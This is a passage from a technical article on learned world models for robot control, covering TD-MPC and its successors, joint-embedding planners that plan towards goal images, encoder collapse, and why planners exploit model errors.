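Rewards alone also provide little training signal. EfficientZero, a 2021 successor to MuZero, added a loss that pulls each predicted latent state towards the encoding of what the agent observed next. *Temporal Difference Learning for Model Predictive Control* (Hansen, Wang and Su, 2022) compared the two on the cartpole task after 100,000 steps and reported scores of 219 for MuZero and 813 for EfficientZero. EfficientZero also had 20,000 extra training updates before the test, so the improvement can't be attributed to the new loss alone.

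### TD-MPC: a learned value at the end of the horizon

Hansen and colleagues brought these ideas to continuous control in March 2022, three months before LeCun posted his paper. Their agent, TD-MPC, has an encoder, a predictor, a reward network $R$, a value network $Q$ and a policy $\pi$. It has no decoder, the network that would turn latent states back into images. For each step of a recorded sequence, training reduces

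$$c_1 \big(R(s_t,a_t) - r_t\big)^2 + c_2 \big(Q(s_t,a_t) - q_t\big)^2 + c_3 \big\| \mathrm{Pred}(s_t,a_t) - \overline{\mathrm{Enc}}(o_{t+1}) \big\|^2,$$

$$q_t = r_t + \gamma\, \overline{Q}\big(s_{t+1}, \pi(s_{t+1})\big).$$

The bars mark slowly updated copies of the networks, and the constants $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ weight the three terms. The discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The main encoder processes only the first observation in a sequence, and the predictor produces all later latent states, so the loss trains the networks over whole rollouts.

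The last term, the latent consistency loss, is like JEPA in that it compares a prediction with the encoding of the real outcome instead of with its pixels. On its own, this loss has a useless solution in which the encoder gives every observation the same latent state. The reward and value terms discourage this, because a constant latent state can't predict rewards that vary.

*Temporal difference learning* gets its name from the target $q_t$, which is the next reward plus the estimate one moment later. Training each estimate on this target gradually lets distant rewards affect the estimates for earlier states. $Q$ therefore estimates all future reward, unlike the critic in LeCun's simplest formula.

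At each decision, the planner solves

$$\max_{a_0,\dots,a_{H-1}} \; \sum_{k=0}^{H-1} \gamma^k R(s_k,a_k) + \gamma^H Q\big(s_H, \pi(s_H)\big), \qquad s_{k+1} = \mathrm{Pred}(s_k,a_k).$$

Changing the sign turns this into the standard MPC problem without constraints, with stage cost $-\gamma^k R$ and terminal cost $-\gamma^H Q$. The value enters only once, at the end, which avoids the double counting in LeCun's formula.

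The resemblance to classical MPC extends to the condition on the terminal cost. Without discounting, the exact value function of the policy $\pi$ satisfies $Q(s,\pi(s)) = R + Q(s',\pi(s'))$, where $s'$ is the next state. Writing $F = -Q$ and $\ell = -R$ gives $F(s') = F(s) - \ell$, which is the classical condition with equality and with the policy as the backup controller. In classical MPC, the engineer has to prove that the condition holds for every state in the terminal set. TD-MPC only reduces its average violation on recorded data, so the learned value doesn't provide the same stability guarantee.

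Suppose a robot can go left and earn 1 on each of the next three steps and nothing afterwards, or go right and earn 10 after twenty steps. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a horizon of 3, the predicted discounted rewards total 2.97 for left and 0 for right. An accurate value function adds 0 for left and 8.18 for right, so the robot goes right, even though its rollouts end well before the reward.

TD-MPC used a horizon of 5 and a version of MPPI that averages only the best 64 sequences. About 5% of the candidates came from the policy, and each search started from the previous plan. Six rounds of 512 candidates, plus those from the policy, took about 16,000 predictor calls, compared with PlaNet's 120,000. Early in training, the horizon grew from 1 to 5 so that the planner wouldn't rely on a poor model.

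Hansen and colleagues tested TD-MPC on 92 tasks and reported the first documented solution of the dog tasks. They also tested a planner that used the true simulator and a horizon twice as long, but no learned value function. It did well at walking and running but failed when rewards were sparse. That planner sampled fewer candidate action sequences, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled, but more samples help little when no reward lies within the horizon.

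TD-MPC needed more computation per training step than Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a standard method that learns a policy without a model. On a simulated humanoid, 500,000 steps took 12.9 hours with TD-MPC and 1.8 hours with SAC. But TD-MPC needed far fewer steps to learn to stand, so both methods learned it in a little over nine hours. TD-MPC's trained policy also worked without search, but generally scored lower than the planner.

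### TD-MPC2: one set of settings for many tasks

The original TD-MPC needed separate tuning for some tasks, and on others its gradients exploded. In *TD-MPC2*, Hansen, Su and Wang (2023) kept the planning procedure and made the networks more stable. They split the latent state into groups of eight positive numbers that add up to 1, so it can't grow without limit. They predicted rewards and values by classifying them into 101 bins on a logarithmic scale, which stops tasks with large rewards from dominating training. They also used five value networks instead of two, and computed each training target from the lower of two randomly chosen estimates to counter overoptimism.

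The horizon fell to 3, which required about 9,200 predictor calls per decision on most tasks. With the same settings on all 104 tasks, a 5-million-parameter model outperformed SAC, DreamerV3 and the original TD-MPC overall in each of four task families. On the hardest manipulation task, picking up any of 74 household objects, it succeeded more than 60% of the time, while the other methods failed to learn within the same number of steps. On ten tasks with image input, it only matched the best existing methods.

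Hansen and colleagues also trained single models on 80 tasks at once, using 545 million steps recorded from 240 agents that had each learned one task. Each score below is an average of success rates and scaled rewards, with a maximum of 100.

| Parameters (millions) | Score | Training time (days on one graphics card) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.0 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 49.5 | 4.2 |
| 19 | 57.1 | 5.3 |
| 48 | 68.0 | 12 |
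| 317 | 70.6 | 33 |

Hansen and colleagues saw no sign that performance had levelled off, which seems optimistic because the last increase in model size multiplied the parameters by more than six and added only 2.6 points. Penalising plans on which the value networks disagreed took less compute and helped the 19-million-parameter model more, raising its score from 56.5 to 62.0. This penalty treats disagreement as a sign of missing data, much as PETS does. A penalty ten times as strong lowered the score to 44.1 because the planner became too cautious.

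*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an overview from August 2026, still counts TD-MPC2 among the strongest model-based agents for continuous control. It lists robustness, reliable deployment and transfer between tasks as open problems.

### When the value is wrong

Errors in a learned value also affect any planner that relies on it. If the value network in the left-or-right example wrongly predicts 6 more after the robot goes left, the total for left rises to 8.79 and the robot turns the wrong way. In ordinary trial and error, the robot would find nothing there and correct the estimate.

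Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *TD-M(PC)²* that this correction often fails in TD-MPC2. They compared the value network's estimates with the rewards its policy actually collected. The estimates were too high by 15% for a simple hopping robot, 231% for a trotting dog and 2,159% for a running humanoid with 61 controls.

They attribute this to a mismatch between the planner and the policy. The training target $q_t$ uses the value of the action the policy would choose, but the agent takes the actions the planner chooses. If the policy favours a bad action with an inflated value, the planner may look ahead and avoid it. The agent then never learns how bad the action is, and the inflated value spreads to other states through later targets.

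A longer horizon makes the planner less dependent on the value, but not by much at these settings. Lin and colleagues prove that planning $H$ steps ahead multiplies this dependence by at most $\gamma^{H-1}$, compared with choosing the action that looks best one step ahead. For $\gamma = 0.99$ and $H = 3$, this factor is 0.98, so the guaranteed reduction is only 2%.

Their remedy changes the policy's training, in fewer than ten lines of code. The policy now maximises

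$$Q(s,a) - \alpha \ln \pi(a \mid s) + \beta \ln \mu(a \mid s),$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution of actions the planner chose in that state. The $\alpha$ term keeps the policy varied, and the $\beta$ term keeps it close to actions the agent has tried. After two million steps, the average return on humanoid locomotion tasks was more than double that of TD-MPC2, although the gain on seven DMControl tasks was slight. In two tasks, a policy that only imitated the planner did nearly as well. LeCun proposed such imitation to save computation, but here it also made the critic more accurate.

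Planning during training can also help the value network. *Dream-MPC* (2026) examined a TD-MPC2 agent trained to control a running dog without using its planner. The agent's value network underestimated good actions and gave almost the same value to every episode, apparently because the agent had never tried anything better. Training with the planner partly corrected this because the agent explored more widely.

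### From 80 tasks to 200

*Learning Massively Multitask World Models for Continuous Control* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2025) introduces Newt, the largest successor, which extends TD-MPC2 to 200 tasks in ten families, including walking robots, object manipulation and Atari games. Newt identifies each task from a written instruction. It first trains on 10 to 40 demonstrations per task, then practises all the tasks together for 100 million steps.

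Immediately after learning from the demonstrations, planning worked worse than the policy alone because the value network was still inaccurate. Hansen and colleagues therefore biased the planner towards the policy and gradually removed the bias over the first 12% of training. Newt's final average score was 0.438 out of 1, higher than that of two standard reinforcement learning methods. In Atari and two other task families, it often did little better than a policy that only copied the demonstrations.

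Newt's latent predictions remained useful for much longer than the 3-step rollouts it was trained on. On most of eight test tasks, it could execute plans of up to 48 steps without new observations and perform almost as well as when it replanned. The failures included a simulated lander that reached its target but didn't slow down.

Newt also transferred some of what it had learned to new tasks. On 20 of them, it scored 0.192 before any practice and 0.868 after 100,000 steps, compared with 0.013 and 0.480 for an agent starting from scratch. It understood language less well. When told to push an object whose name hadn't appeared in training, it succeeded 0.3% of the time. Calling the object a "cube", an incorrect name that had appeared in training, raised this to 21%.

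### The need for rewards and trials

These agents, from PlaNet to Newt, learn their objective from a reward that must be computed after every action. In a simulator, a short program can compute this reward from the exact positions of the objects, but a real robot clearing a dinner table would need a detector that measures how clear the table is. In LeCun's agent, the designer builds in the intrinsic cost, so the agent can apply it to imagined states without first learning by trial what earns a reward.

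The agents also need a great deal of practice, whereas LeCun hoped that a world model could learn mostly by watching. TD-MPC2 practised its hardest tasks for 14 million steps each. At 50 steps a second, a real robot would need about 78 hours to practise one such task that much, compared with the 20 hours a teenager needs to learn to drive in LeCun's example. Models trained on recorded data still depend on practice by other agents. The 80-task model ran no trials of its own, but its data came from 240 agents that had. Newt's demonstrations came from 200 single-task agents, which had practised for a billion steps in total.

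Training on rewards also narrows what a model learns. When Hansen and colleagues moved the original TD-MPC from walking to running, the encoder transferred well, but the predictor was more specific to the old task. A model trained without rewards could in principle serve any goal and learn from recordings that have no reward labels. *Delta-JEPA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a world model this way, but without reward and value losses it needs another way to keep the latent states from collapsing to a constant. The planner also needs a new objective. In 2023 the TD-MPC2 paper suggested using the distance between the current observation and a goal in a learned representation, but called the use of such rewards in large-scale training an open problem.

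## How do joint-embedding world models plan toward a goal image?

A world model trained without rewards doesn't provide a goal for planning, so joint-embedding planners use a photograph of the desired result. A user supplies the image, for example of a cup standing on a shelf, and the planner searches for actions that would make the camera show the same scene. It compares latent states, so the model never has to generate an image. LeCun co-wrote most of the papers described here. Their systems implement the encoder, the predictor and the Mode-2 loop of his 2022 proposal, but use the goal image in place of the intrinsic cost, critic and configurator.

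### From two images to an action

The training data are recordings of observations and actions. Training adjusts the predictor, and in some systems the encoder too, to reduce

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} = \big\| \mathrm{Pred}(\mathrm{Enc}(o_t), a_t) - \mathrm{Enc}(o_{t+1}) \big\|^2,$$

averaged over the recorded steps. This is the latent consistency loss of TD-MPC without the reward and value terms. Most predictors also take in a few earlier frames.

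To plan, the agent encodes the current image $o_0$ and the goal image $o_g$, and solves

$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{H-1}} \big\| \hat s_H - \mathrm{Enc}(o_g) \big\|^2, \qquad \hat s_0 = \mathrm{Enc}(o_0), \quad \hat s_{k+1} = \mathrm{Pred}(\hat s_k, a_k).$$

In classical MPC terms, this objective is a terminal cost with no stage costs and no terminal set. The agent usually searches for a plan with CEM, executes some or all of it, takes a new picture and plans again. The trained model isn't specific to any goal, so a new task only requires a new goal image.

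A cost that counts only the last state can make the agent delay. Suppose the toy cart starts at rest at 0, has to end at rest at 2, and plans five steps ahead. The plan 1, 0, −1, 0, 0 arrives early and stays there. The plan 0, 0, 1, 0, −1 waits for two steps and arrives at the last step. Both have a cost of zero. If the cart picks the second plan, executes its first action and replans, it is still at 0 and may wait again. In *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, Vesessook and Yang studied planners that execute only part of each plan. They restored performance on Push-T and a two-room navigation task by scoring the state at the end of the executed part instead of at the end of the horizon. With their standard settings, DINO-WM and LeWorldModel avoid this problem by executing the whole plan before replanning.

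### Why the encoder can collapse

Like TD-MPC's consistency loss, the prediction loss falls to zero if the encoder returns the same vector for every image and the predictor repeats it, a failure researchers call *collapse*. The planning cost is then also zero for any actions, so the planner has no basis for choosing among them.

Training can drift gradually into collapse because shrinking the latent states keeps lowering the loss. If the encoder shrinks every latent state to a tenth of its size and the predictor adjusts to match, the squared error falls to a hundredth of its previous value, although the model has learned nothing new about the world. Joint-embedding models have neither PlaNet's image reconstruction nor TD-MPC's reward prediction to prevent this, so they need another way to prevent it.

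The simplest way to prevent collapse is not to train the encoder. DINO-WM uses DINOv2, an encoder that Meta had already trained on a large collection of images, and keeps its weights fixed. The target $\mathrm{Enc}(o_{t+1})$ can't change during training, so the predictor can lower the loss only by predicting better. The drawback is that the planner can use only the information DINOv2 encodes.

A second defence trains the encoder but penalises latent states that vary too little. PLDM, a small world model that generalised better than several reinforcement learning methods in 2D navigation, adds two main terms for this purpose. For latent states with $D$ coordinates, they are

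$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_{d} \max\big(0,\; 1 - \mathrm{std}(s_d)\big) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1}{D}\sum_{i \neq j} \mathrm{Cov}(s_i, s_j)^2,$$

with the standard deviations and covariances computed over a batch of training examples. The first term makes each coordinate vary. On its own it would still accept an encoder that copies the robot's horizontal position into every coordinate, since each copy varies enough. The second term rules this out, because identical coordinates have a large covariance. PLDM's full loss has seven terms and six weights to tune.

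Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, replaced all of PLDM's extra terms with one. Their regulariser, SIGReg (Sketched-Isotropic-Gaussian Regularizer), pushes the latent states in a batch towards a standard bell curve in every direction. It projects them onto $M$ random directions $u^{(m)}$ of length 1 and tests each set of projections separately:

$$\mathrm{SIGReg} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \int w(t)\, \Big| \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} e^{\,i t\, u^{(m)} \cdot s_n} - e^{-t^2/2} \Big|^2 dt .$$

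Here $N$ is the number of latent states and $w(t)$ is a weighting function. The average inside the bars is the characteristic function of the projected values, which completely determines their distribution. For a standard bell curve, it equals $e^{-t^2/2}$. If the encoder has collapsed to the zero vector, it equals 1 for every $t$. At $t = 2$, the bell curve's characteristic function is 0.14, so the squared gap is 0.75 and the penalty is large. SIGReg also penalizes an encoder that copies one number into every coordinate, because any direction whose entries add up to zero projects all of its latent states to zero.

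Testing directions one at a time is enough in principle because, by the Cramér-Wold theorem, a distribution's projections onto all directions determine it. In practice, LeWorldModel uses 1,024 directions. Its complete loss is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \lambda\, \mathrm{SIGReg}$, where $\lambda$ is the only weight to tune. On Push-T, the success rate stayed above 80% for any $\lambda$ between 0.01 and 0.2.

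V-JEPA 2, a video encoder described below, uses another method to prevent representation collapse during training. Its prediction targets come from a slowly updated copy of the encoder, and no gradients pass through that copy. This works, but Maes and colleagues point out that the method doesn't in general minimise any well-defined objective, so its success is hard to explain.

None of these defences ensures that the latent state contains what the planner needs. SIGReg requires the latent states to be varied and the prediction loss requires them to be predictable, but an encoder could satisfy both and still leave out the angle of a block. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) reports this failure in models trained with SIGReg and calls it "physical representation laziness". Training the models to also output physical variables improved their predictions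 and planning, especially when data were scarce. LeCun had suggested such extra outputs in 2022.

### DINO-WM: planning on frozen image features

In *DINO-WM*, Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024) tested the frozen-encoder version in six simulated settings. Two were navigation tasks, a maze and a wall with a door. In the other four, a robot arm had to reach a given pose, a pusher had to slide a T-shaped block (Push-T), and an arm had to arrange a rope or gather loose particles into a square. They trained the predictor on recorded episodes and used CEM to plan.

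DINOv2 divides an image into a grid of patches and returns a vector for each one. It can also summarise the whole image in a single vector. The table gives success rates in percent over 50 trials and includes both versions of DINO-WM. IRIS and DreamerV3 are world models that learn by reconstructing images. These two and TD-MPC2 normally learn from rewards, but here all three trained on the same reward-free recordings as DINO-WM.

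| World model | Maze | Wall | Reach | Push-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS | 74 | 4 | 18 | 32 |
| DreamerV3 | 100 | 100 | 64 | 30 |
| TD-MPC2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DINO-WM, one vector per image | 96 | 58 | 60 | 44 |
| DINO-WM, one vector per patch | 98 | 96 | 92 | 90 |

TD-MPC2 relies on rewards to prevent collapse, so collapse would explain its scores of zero when they are removed. Zhou and colleagues say only that it couldn't learn good latent states without rewards. The comparison shows that such models need a replacement for the reward, but not how well they work with one.

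Using patches instead of one summary vector improved results on the harder tasks. One vector was enough for the maze, but on Push-T it halved the success rate, probably because it loses the exact positions of the pusher and the block. Patches also did better on the rope and particle tasks. The average distance between the final and desired arrangements of the rope was 0.41 with patches, 0.84 with one vector, and 1.11 for IRIS, the best of the other systems.

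Zhou and colleagues also tested DINO-WM in settings that differed from its training data. When the wall and its door were in new positions, it succeeded in 82% of trials, compared with 76% for DreamerV3. After training on four block shapes, it succeeded in 34% of trials with new shapes, compared with 18% for DreamerV3. The predictor had learned something general about walls and doors, but much less about how an unfamiliar shape moves when pushed.

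### LeWorldModel: training the encoder as well

DINO-WM's patches make planning slow because the predictor has to process about 200 vectors for every imagined frame. LeWorldModel compresses each frame to one vector of 192 numbers and learns the encoder together with the predictor. It has 15 million parameters and trains on one graphics card in a few hours. With the same CEM search, it planned in under a second, up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM.

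On Push-T, LeWorldModel succeeded in 96% of trials, compared with 92% for DINO-WM and 78% for PLDM, averaged over three training runs and 50 test problems. One vector per image can therefore be enough if the encoder learns from the task's own images. LeWorldModel also beat both systems on a two-joint reaching task, but DINO-WM did slightly better at moving a cube with a simulated 3D arm.

LeWorldModel compared least well with the other models on the simplest task, in which a dot moves between two rooms. Maes and colleagues suggest that SIGReg is the cause, because it pushes the latent states to spread over 192 dimensions when the dot's position takes only two numbers. But they trained *probes*, small networks that estimate physical quantities from a latent state, and these recovered the dot's position as accurately from LeWorldModel as from PLDM. The encoder had kept the position, so the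 problem must be in the predictor or the planning.

Other probes could estimate the cube's position from LeWorldModel's latent state much better than its orientation. The correlation was 0.999 for position but only 0.16 for orientation. DINO-WM's correlation for orientation was also low, at 0.30. A planner using either model can therefore check whether a cube is in the right place, but can hardly check whether it faces the right way.

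The experiments also bear on LeCun's argument against predicting pixels. When Maes and colleagues added a loss for reconstructing the image, success on Push-T fell from 96% to 86%. They think the extra loss makes the encoder keep visual details that don't matter for control. But smaller choices mattered just as much. Without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, success fell to 78%, the same as PLDM's score. The comparison between loss functions therefore depends heavily on how well each system was tuned.

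Maes and colleagues list short planning horizons as one of the model's limits and propose hierarchical world models to address it. Their test goals were only 25 motor commands away, a distance that a single plan covers.

### V-JEPA 2-AC: real robot arms

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) applied this approach to real robots in *V-JEPA 2*. They first trained a billion-parameter video encoder on more than a million hours of internet video without action labels, by hiding parts of each clip and predicting their latent representations. They then froze the encoder and trained a separate 300-million-parameter predictor on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. The resulting model is called V-JEPA 2-AC (action-conditioned).

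The robot recordings came from Droid, a public dataset in which people remotely operate a Franka arm. Each action is seven numbers that give the change in the gripper's position, orientation and opening. Training combined two losses, both based on absolute rather than squared differences. The first scored one-step predictions from real frames. The second scored predictions two steps ahead, made by feeding the predictor's own output back in, to train it to handle its own errors.

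CEM planned one action ahead, limited to about 13 cm of movement, by searching 800 samples over ten rounds. Planning each action took 16 seconds. Assran and colleagues tested the model on arms in two laboratories that had contributed no data to Droid, with ten trials per task in each. They compared it with Octo, a policy they trained further on Droid to imitate the recorded movements.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC (%) | Octo (%) |
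|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100 | 100 |
| Grasp a cup | 65 | 15 |
| Grasp a box | 25 | 0 |
| Carry a cup | 75 | 15 |
| Carry a box | 75 | 70 |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80 | 15 |
| Pick up and place a box | 65 | 10 |

The arm succeeded more often at picking up and placing cups than at grasping them, even though picking up includes grasping. The difference is only three successes, with 20 trials per task, and the planner had more help in the pick-and-place trials. It received three subgoal images in turn, showing the object in the gripper, near its destination, and in place, and switched between them after a fixed number of steps. Planning one action ahead works only if each action can bring the scene closer to the goal image. To move a cup, the arm may first have to move away from the cup's destination, so a person had to supply the subgoals. LeCun's configurator would have to find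 them without human help.

Frequent replanning made up for some inaccuracy in the model's predictions. In one reaching test, the correct action was a 10 cm move sideways, but the predicted cost was lowest at about 5 cm. An arm that moves half the distance and then replans from a new image still reaches the goal. In the three reaching tests, the gripper ended within 4 cm of its goal.

Assran and colleagues also planned with Cosmos, a video-generation model, after training it further on Droid. Cosmos needed four minutes to plan each action, even with a tenth as many samples as the joint-embedding model, so one pick-and-place attempt would take more than an hour. It reached the goal position in 80% of trials but never completed a pick-and-place task. Predicting in latent space was therefore more practical on the same graphics card, although Cosmos also had a smaller search.

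The method is sensitive to camera position. V-JEPA 2-AC has to infer from the image which direction is "forward" for the arm, often when the arm's base is out of view. Assran and colleagues tried several camera positions by hand before they found one that worked for all the experiments.

In the newest real-arm result, from November 2026, Hu and colleagues' noise-based planner beat a deterministic predictor. They ran 20 trials on each of five tasks, and a person who didn't know which planner had run judged success from video. Hu and colleagues used the frozen V-JEPA 2 encoder with two cameras and also began by training the predictor on Droid. But they used a different model of arm and trained the predictor further on 200 recordings from it before the test.

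### What "zero-shot" covers

Researchers describe most of these results as *zero-shot*, meaning that the planner received no reward for the task and no demonstrations labelled as solutions to it, and that the model had no further training for it. Every system had already learned from recordings of observations paired with actions in the same environment or one much like it, so the term does not imply a new setting.

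DINO-WM and LeWorldModel trained on thousands of episodes from the same simulators used to test them. Zhou and colleagues stress that DINO-WM needs no expert demonstrations, but Maes and colleagues describe the Push-T dataset that both systems use as 20,000 expert episodes. Maes and colleagues also took the start and goal of each test problem from a recording, 25 steps apart, so each problem has a recorded solution. V-JEPA 2-AC had a stronger test because the laboratories and objects were new, although the make of arm was the same as in training.

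V-JEPA 2-AC learns from more than 16,000 hours of video for each hour of robot data, and by that measure it comes close to LeCun's hope of learning mostly by watching. It still needs action labels, which have to cover the kinds of movement the planner will consider. Zhou and colleagues list the need for this coverage as DINO-WM's first limitation, because such data is hard to collect for complex environments.

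### Which design choices matter

These systems differ in so many ways that we can't tell from their scores alone what made them work. In *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?*, Terver, Yang and colleagues (2025) started from DINO-WM and changed one component at a time. Their best settings differed between simulated navigation and real robot data.

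| Component | Simulated navigation | Real manipulation data |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen encoder | DINOv2, small | DINOv3, large |
| Predictor layers | 6 | 12 |
| Longest rollout in training | 2 steps | 6 steps |
| Frames of context in training | 3 | 5 |
| Planner | CEM | CEM |
| Distance to the goal | Squared | Squared |

The DINO encoders, which were trained on still images, clearly beat V-JEPA and V-JEPA 2, even though those two had learned from video. Terver and colleagues think this is because the DINO encoders separate objects more sharply, so only a few patch vectors change when an object moves and its motion is easier to predict. Larger encoders and deeper predictors helped on the real data but not in simulation.

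Training on rollouts makes the predictor slightly less accurate at single steps but makes small errors grow more slowly. In simulation, the loss of single-step accuracy outweighed this benefit when rollouts were longer than two steps. On Droid, the benefit was larger, and six-step rollouts worked best.

Models trained with two frames of context did far better than models trained with one, because a single image doesn't show velocity, which the toy cart's controller needs to decide whether to brake. Readings from the robot's joints also helped. Without them, a simulated arm got close to its goal and then oscillated around it, because small movements near the goal barely changed the latent distance.

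CEM was the best planner overall, but Adam, a common gradient method, performed best on the Metaworld arm tasks, where the arm can move roughly straight to the goal. On the maze, wall and Push-T tasks, gradient planners got stuck in local minima. Maes and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem with LeWorldModel on Push-T, where CEM succeeded in 96% of trials, Adam in 84% and plain gradient descent in 26%.

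Terver and colleagues then combined the best choices. The success rates below are in percent. The last two columns show results in Robocasa, a kitchen simulator, for models trained only on Droid.

| Model | Maze | Wall | Push-T | Metaworld reach | Robocasa reach | Robocasa place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | 81.6 | 64.1 | 66.0 | 44.8 | 19.1 | 21.7 |
| V-JEPA 2-AC, retrained | – | – | – | – | 16.2 | 33.1 |
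| Combined best choices | 83.9 | 78.8 | 70.2 | 58.2 | 25.4 | 30.7 |

The improvement is clear on the wall task and modest on Push-T. In Robocasa, the results varied so much between runs that the ranking of the models isn't reliable. The low scores there indicate how much performance drops when the test looks different from the training data. On recorded videos of a real Franka arm, Terver and colleagues measured how closely the planned actions matched the recorded ones, without running the robot. The combined model scored 48.2, against 42.9 for V-JEPA 2-AC and 39.4 for DINO-WM.

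DINO-WM's success rate on Push-T is 66% in Terver and colleagues' tests, 90% in its original paper and 92% in the LeWorldModel paper. Terver and colleagues averaged over several stages of training and ran 96 episodes at each, while the other two groups tested 50 problems. These protocols differ enough that comparing success rates across papers is unsafe. Terver and colleagues also warn that a model can predict long sequences of actions faithfully and still fail when a planner uses it.

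### A driving test

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AD-E2E-JEPA*, applied this method to driving, using NAVSIM, a benchmark of recorded traffic scenes. The model received two seconds of front-camera images, and the goal was the image the camera recorded four seconds later. A full CEM search would have been too slow for driving, so the planner scored a fixed list of 256 candidate paths and picked the one whose predicted final latent state was closest to the goal.

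Their model keeps a frozen DINOv3 encoder but adds a small trainable network that merges the encoder's patch vectors into a sixteenth as many, each a quarter as long. They train with SIGReg to keep this network from collapsing. A transformer compares every patch with every other, so having 16 times fewer patches means 256 times fewer comparisons. Overall, planning became more than 100 times faster.

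NAVSIM scores driving out of 100 by multiplying a measure of driving quality by several safety terms, so a path that fails a safety check can lose most or all of its points. The table covers 100 scenes. "JEPA-WM" is Terver and colleagues' combined model, adapted to driving.

| Model | Planning time per scene (s) | Score with safety terms | Score without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 0.7 | 48.3 | 73.9 |
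| DINO-WM | 91.8 | 68.3 | 91.4 |
| JEPA-WM | 101.0 | 74.2 | 90.9 |
| AD-E2E-JEPA | 0.8 | 76.6 | 92.4 |

LeWorldModel's single vector was sufficient for Push-T but lost too much information in street scenes. Keeping a few merged patches preserved planning quality at almost the same speed. *Causal-JEPA*, which represents a scene as a handful of objects, reports planning about as well as patch-based models with 1% of their latent features.

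After training on more data and with rollout training, AD-E2E-JEPA scored 67.3 across all 12,146 test scenes when the score included the safety terms, and 84.1 when it didn't. The gap isn't surprising, because the planning cost measures only the distance to the goal image and doesn't penalize collisions or leaving the road. For goals about 20 m away, the chosen paths ended 4.0 m from the correct position on average, and most of that error was along the road rather than across it.

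Scoring 8,192 candidate paths instead of 256 raised the two scores to 72.9 and 86.5, but planning then took 18.2 seconds for four seconds of driving. With either number of paths, the planner needs an image of the road as it will look four seconds later. A car has no such image while driving, so another module would have to supply the goal.

Zhu and colleagues also trained an ordinary driving policy to imitate human drivers, starting from the same encoder and patch-merging network. It scored 85.4 with the safety terms, without access to the future image. With a randomly initialised merging network, the policy still scored 80.2. On this benchmark, then, the world model's training was more useful for preparing a policy than for planning.

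## Why can a plan that looks better to the model do worse in the world?

A planner picks the plan with the lowest predicted cost, but the agent incurs the true cost, which differs from the prediction by the model's error. A planner that compares thousands of plans tends to pick one whose predicted cost is low partly because the model underestimates the true cost. This is called model exploitation, and searching harder can make it worse.

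Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CriticJEPA*, write the predicted cost of a plan $a$ as

$$C_{\text{pred}}(a) = C_{\text{true}}(a) - \epsilon(a),$$

where $\epsilon(a)$ is the model's *optimism* about that plan. A gradient planner moves the plan in the direction

$$-\nabla C_{\text{pred}}(a) = -\nabla C_{\text{true}}(a) + \nabla \epsilon(a).$$

Part of each planning step lowers the true cost, and the rest increases the amount by which the model underestimates that cost. The planner computes only the sum of the two parts, so it can't measure how much of the step is real progress.

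In a simple example, a plan consists of a single push $a$ with a true cost of $1 + (a-1)^2$, so the best push is 1. The training data contain only gentle pushes, and the model underestimates the cost by $a^2/2$. The predicted cost is therefore $\tfrac12 (a-2)^2$.

| Push | Predicted cost | True cost | Optimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

A planner that starts with a push of 0 lowers the true cost until the push reaches 1. The true cost is flat there, so only the model's optimistic error drives the planner further. At a push of 2, the true cost is back where it started, even though the predicted cost has fallen to zero.

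Sampling planners have the same problem, even though they don't use gradients. Suppose every plan has a true cost of 10, and the predictions have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The lowest predicted cost will average about 7.5 among 100 plans and about 6.1 among 10,000, although all the plans are equally good. Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse. *Search or Scoring?* proves that if the errors are independent of the true costs, choosing the plan with the lowest of $N$ predicted costs loses at most $2\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$ on average compared with the best plan, where $\sigma$ is the scale of the errors. The bound grows slowly with the number of plans but in direct proportion to the size of the errors.

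### Why a low prediction error does not prevent it

Developers usually judge a world model by its error on held-out data, recordings they kept out of training. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on the planner's loss that depends instead on $g$, the largest gap between predicted and true cost among the plans the planner considers. The loss is the chosen plan's true cost minus the best plan's true cost. The chosen plan's true cost is at most $g$ above its predicted cost. Its predicted cost is no higher than the best plan's predicted cost, which is at most $g$ above the best plan's true cost. The planner therefore loses at most $2g$. For pushes between 0 and 2 in the example, $g$ is 2, so the bound allows a loss of 4, while the actual loss is 1.

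Held-out error can't replace $g$, because it is an average over the recorded actions, while $g$ is the worst error over the actions the planner tries. If the planner visits some states up to 100 times as often as the data do, the model's mean squared error during planning can be up to 100 times its held-out value. If the planner visits states that the data never contain, the model's error there has no upper limit, even when the held-out error is zero.

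Averaging also treats overestimates and underestimates alike. Overestimating the cost of a bad plan does no harm because the planner ignores that plan, but if the model underestimates the cost, the planner may execute the plan. You et al. call such plans *holes*. They argue that holes can occur only with a nonlinear predictor, because with a linear one the predicted distance to the goal forms a single bowl. But the bottom of that bowl can still be in the wrong place if the real dynamics are nonlinear.

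In experiments with small joint-embedding models, held-out loss had a rank correlation of 0.024 with planning success, while accuracy on the states that the planner's own actions reach had a correlation of 0.62. Three Push-T models had held-out losses between 0.0089 and 0.0103, but their success rates ranged from 78 to 92%. During one training run, the version with the lowest loss succeeded in 90% of trials, while the version from one epoch earlier succeeded in 98%. These numbers are rough because each setting had only three runs. Choosing models by their accuracy on the states the planner reaches worked no better than choosing them by their success rate.

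### What 90 steps of optimisation did

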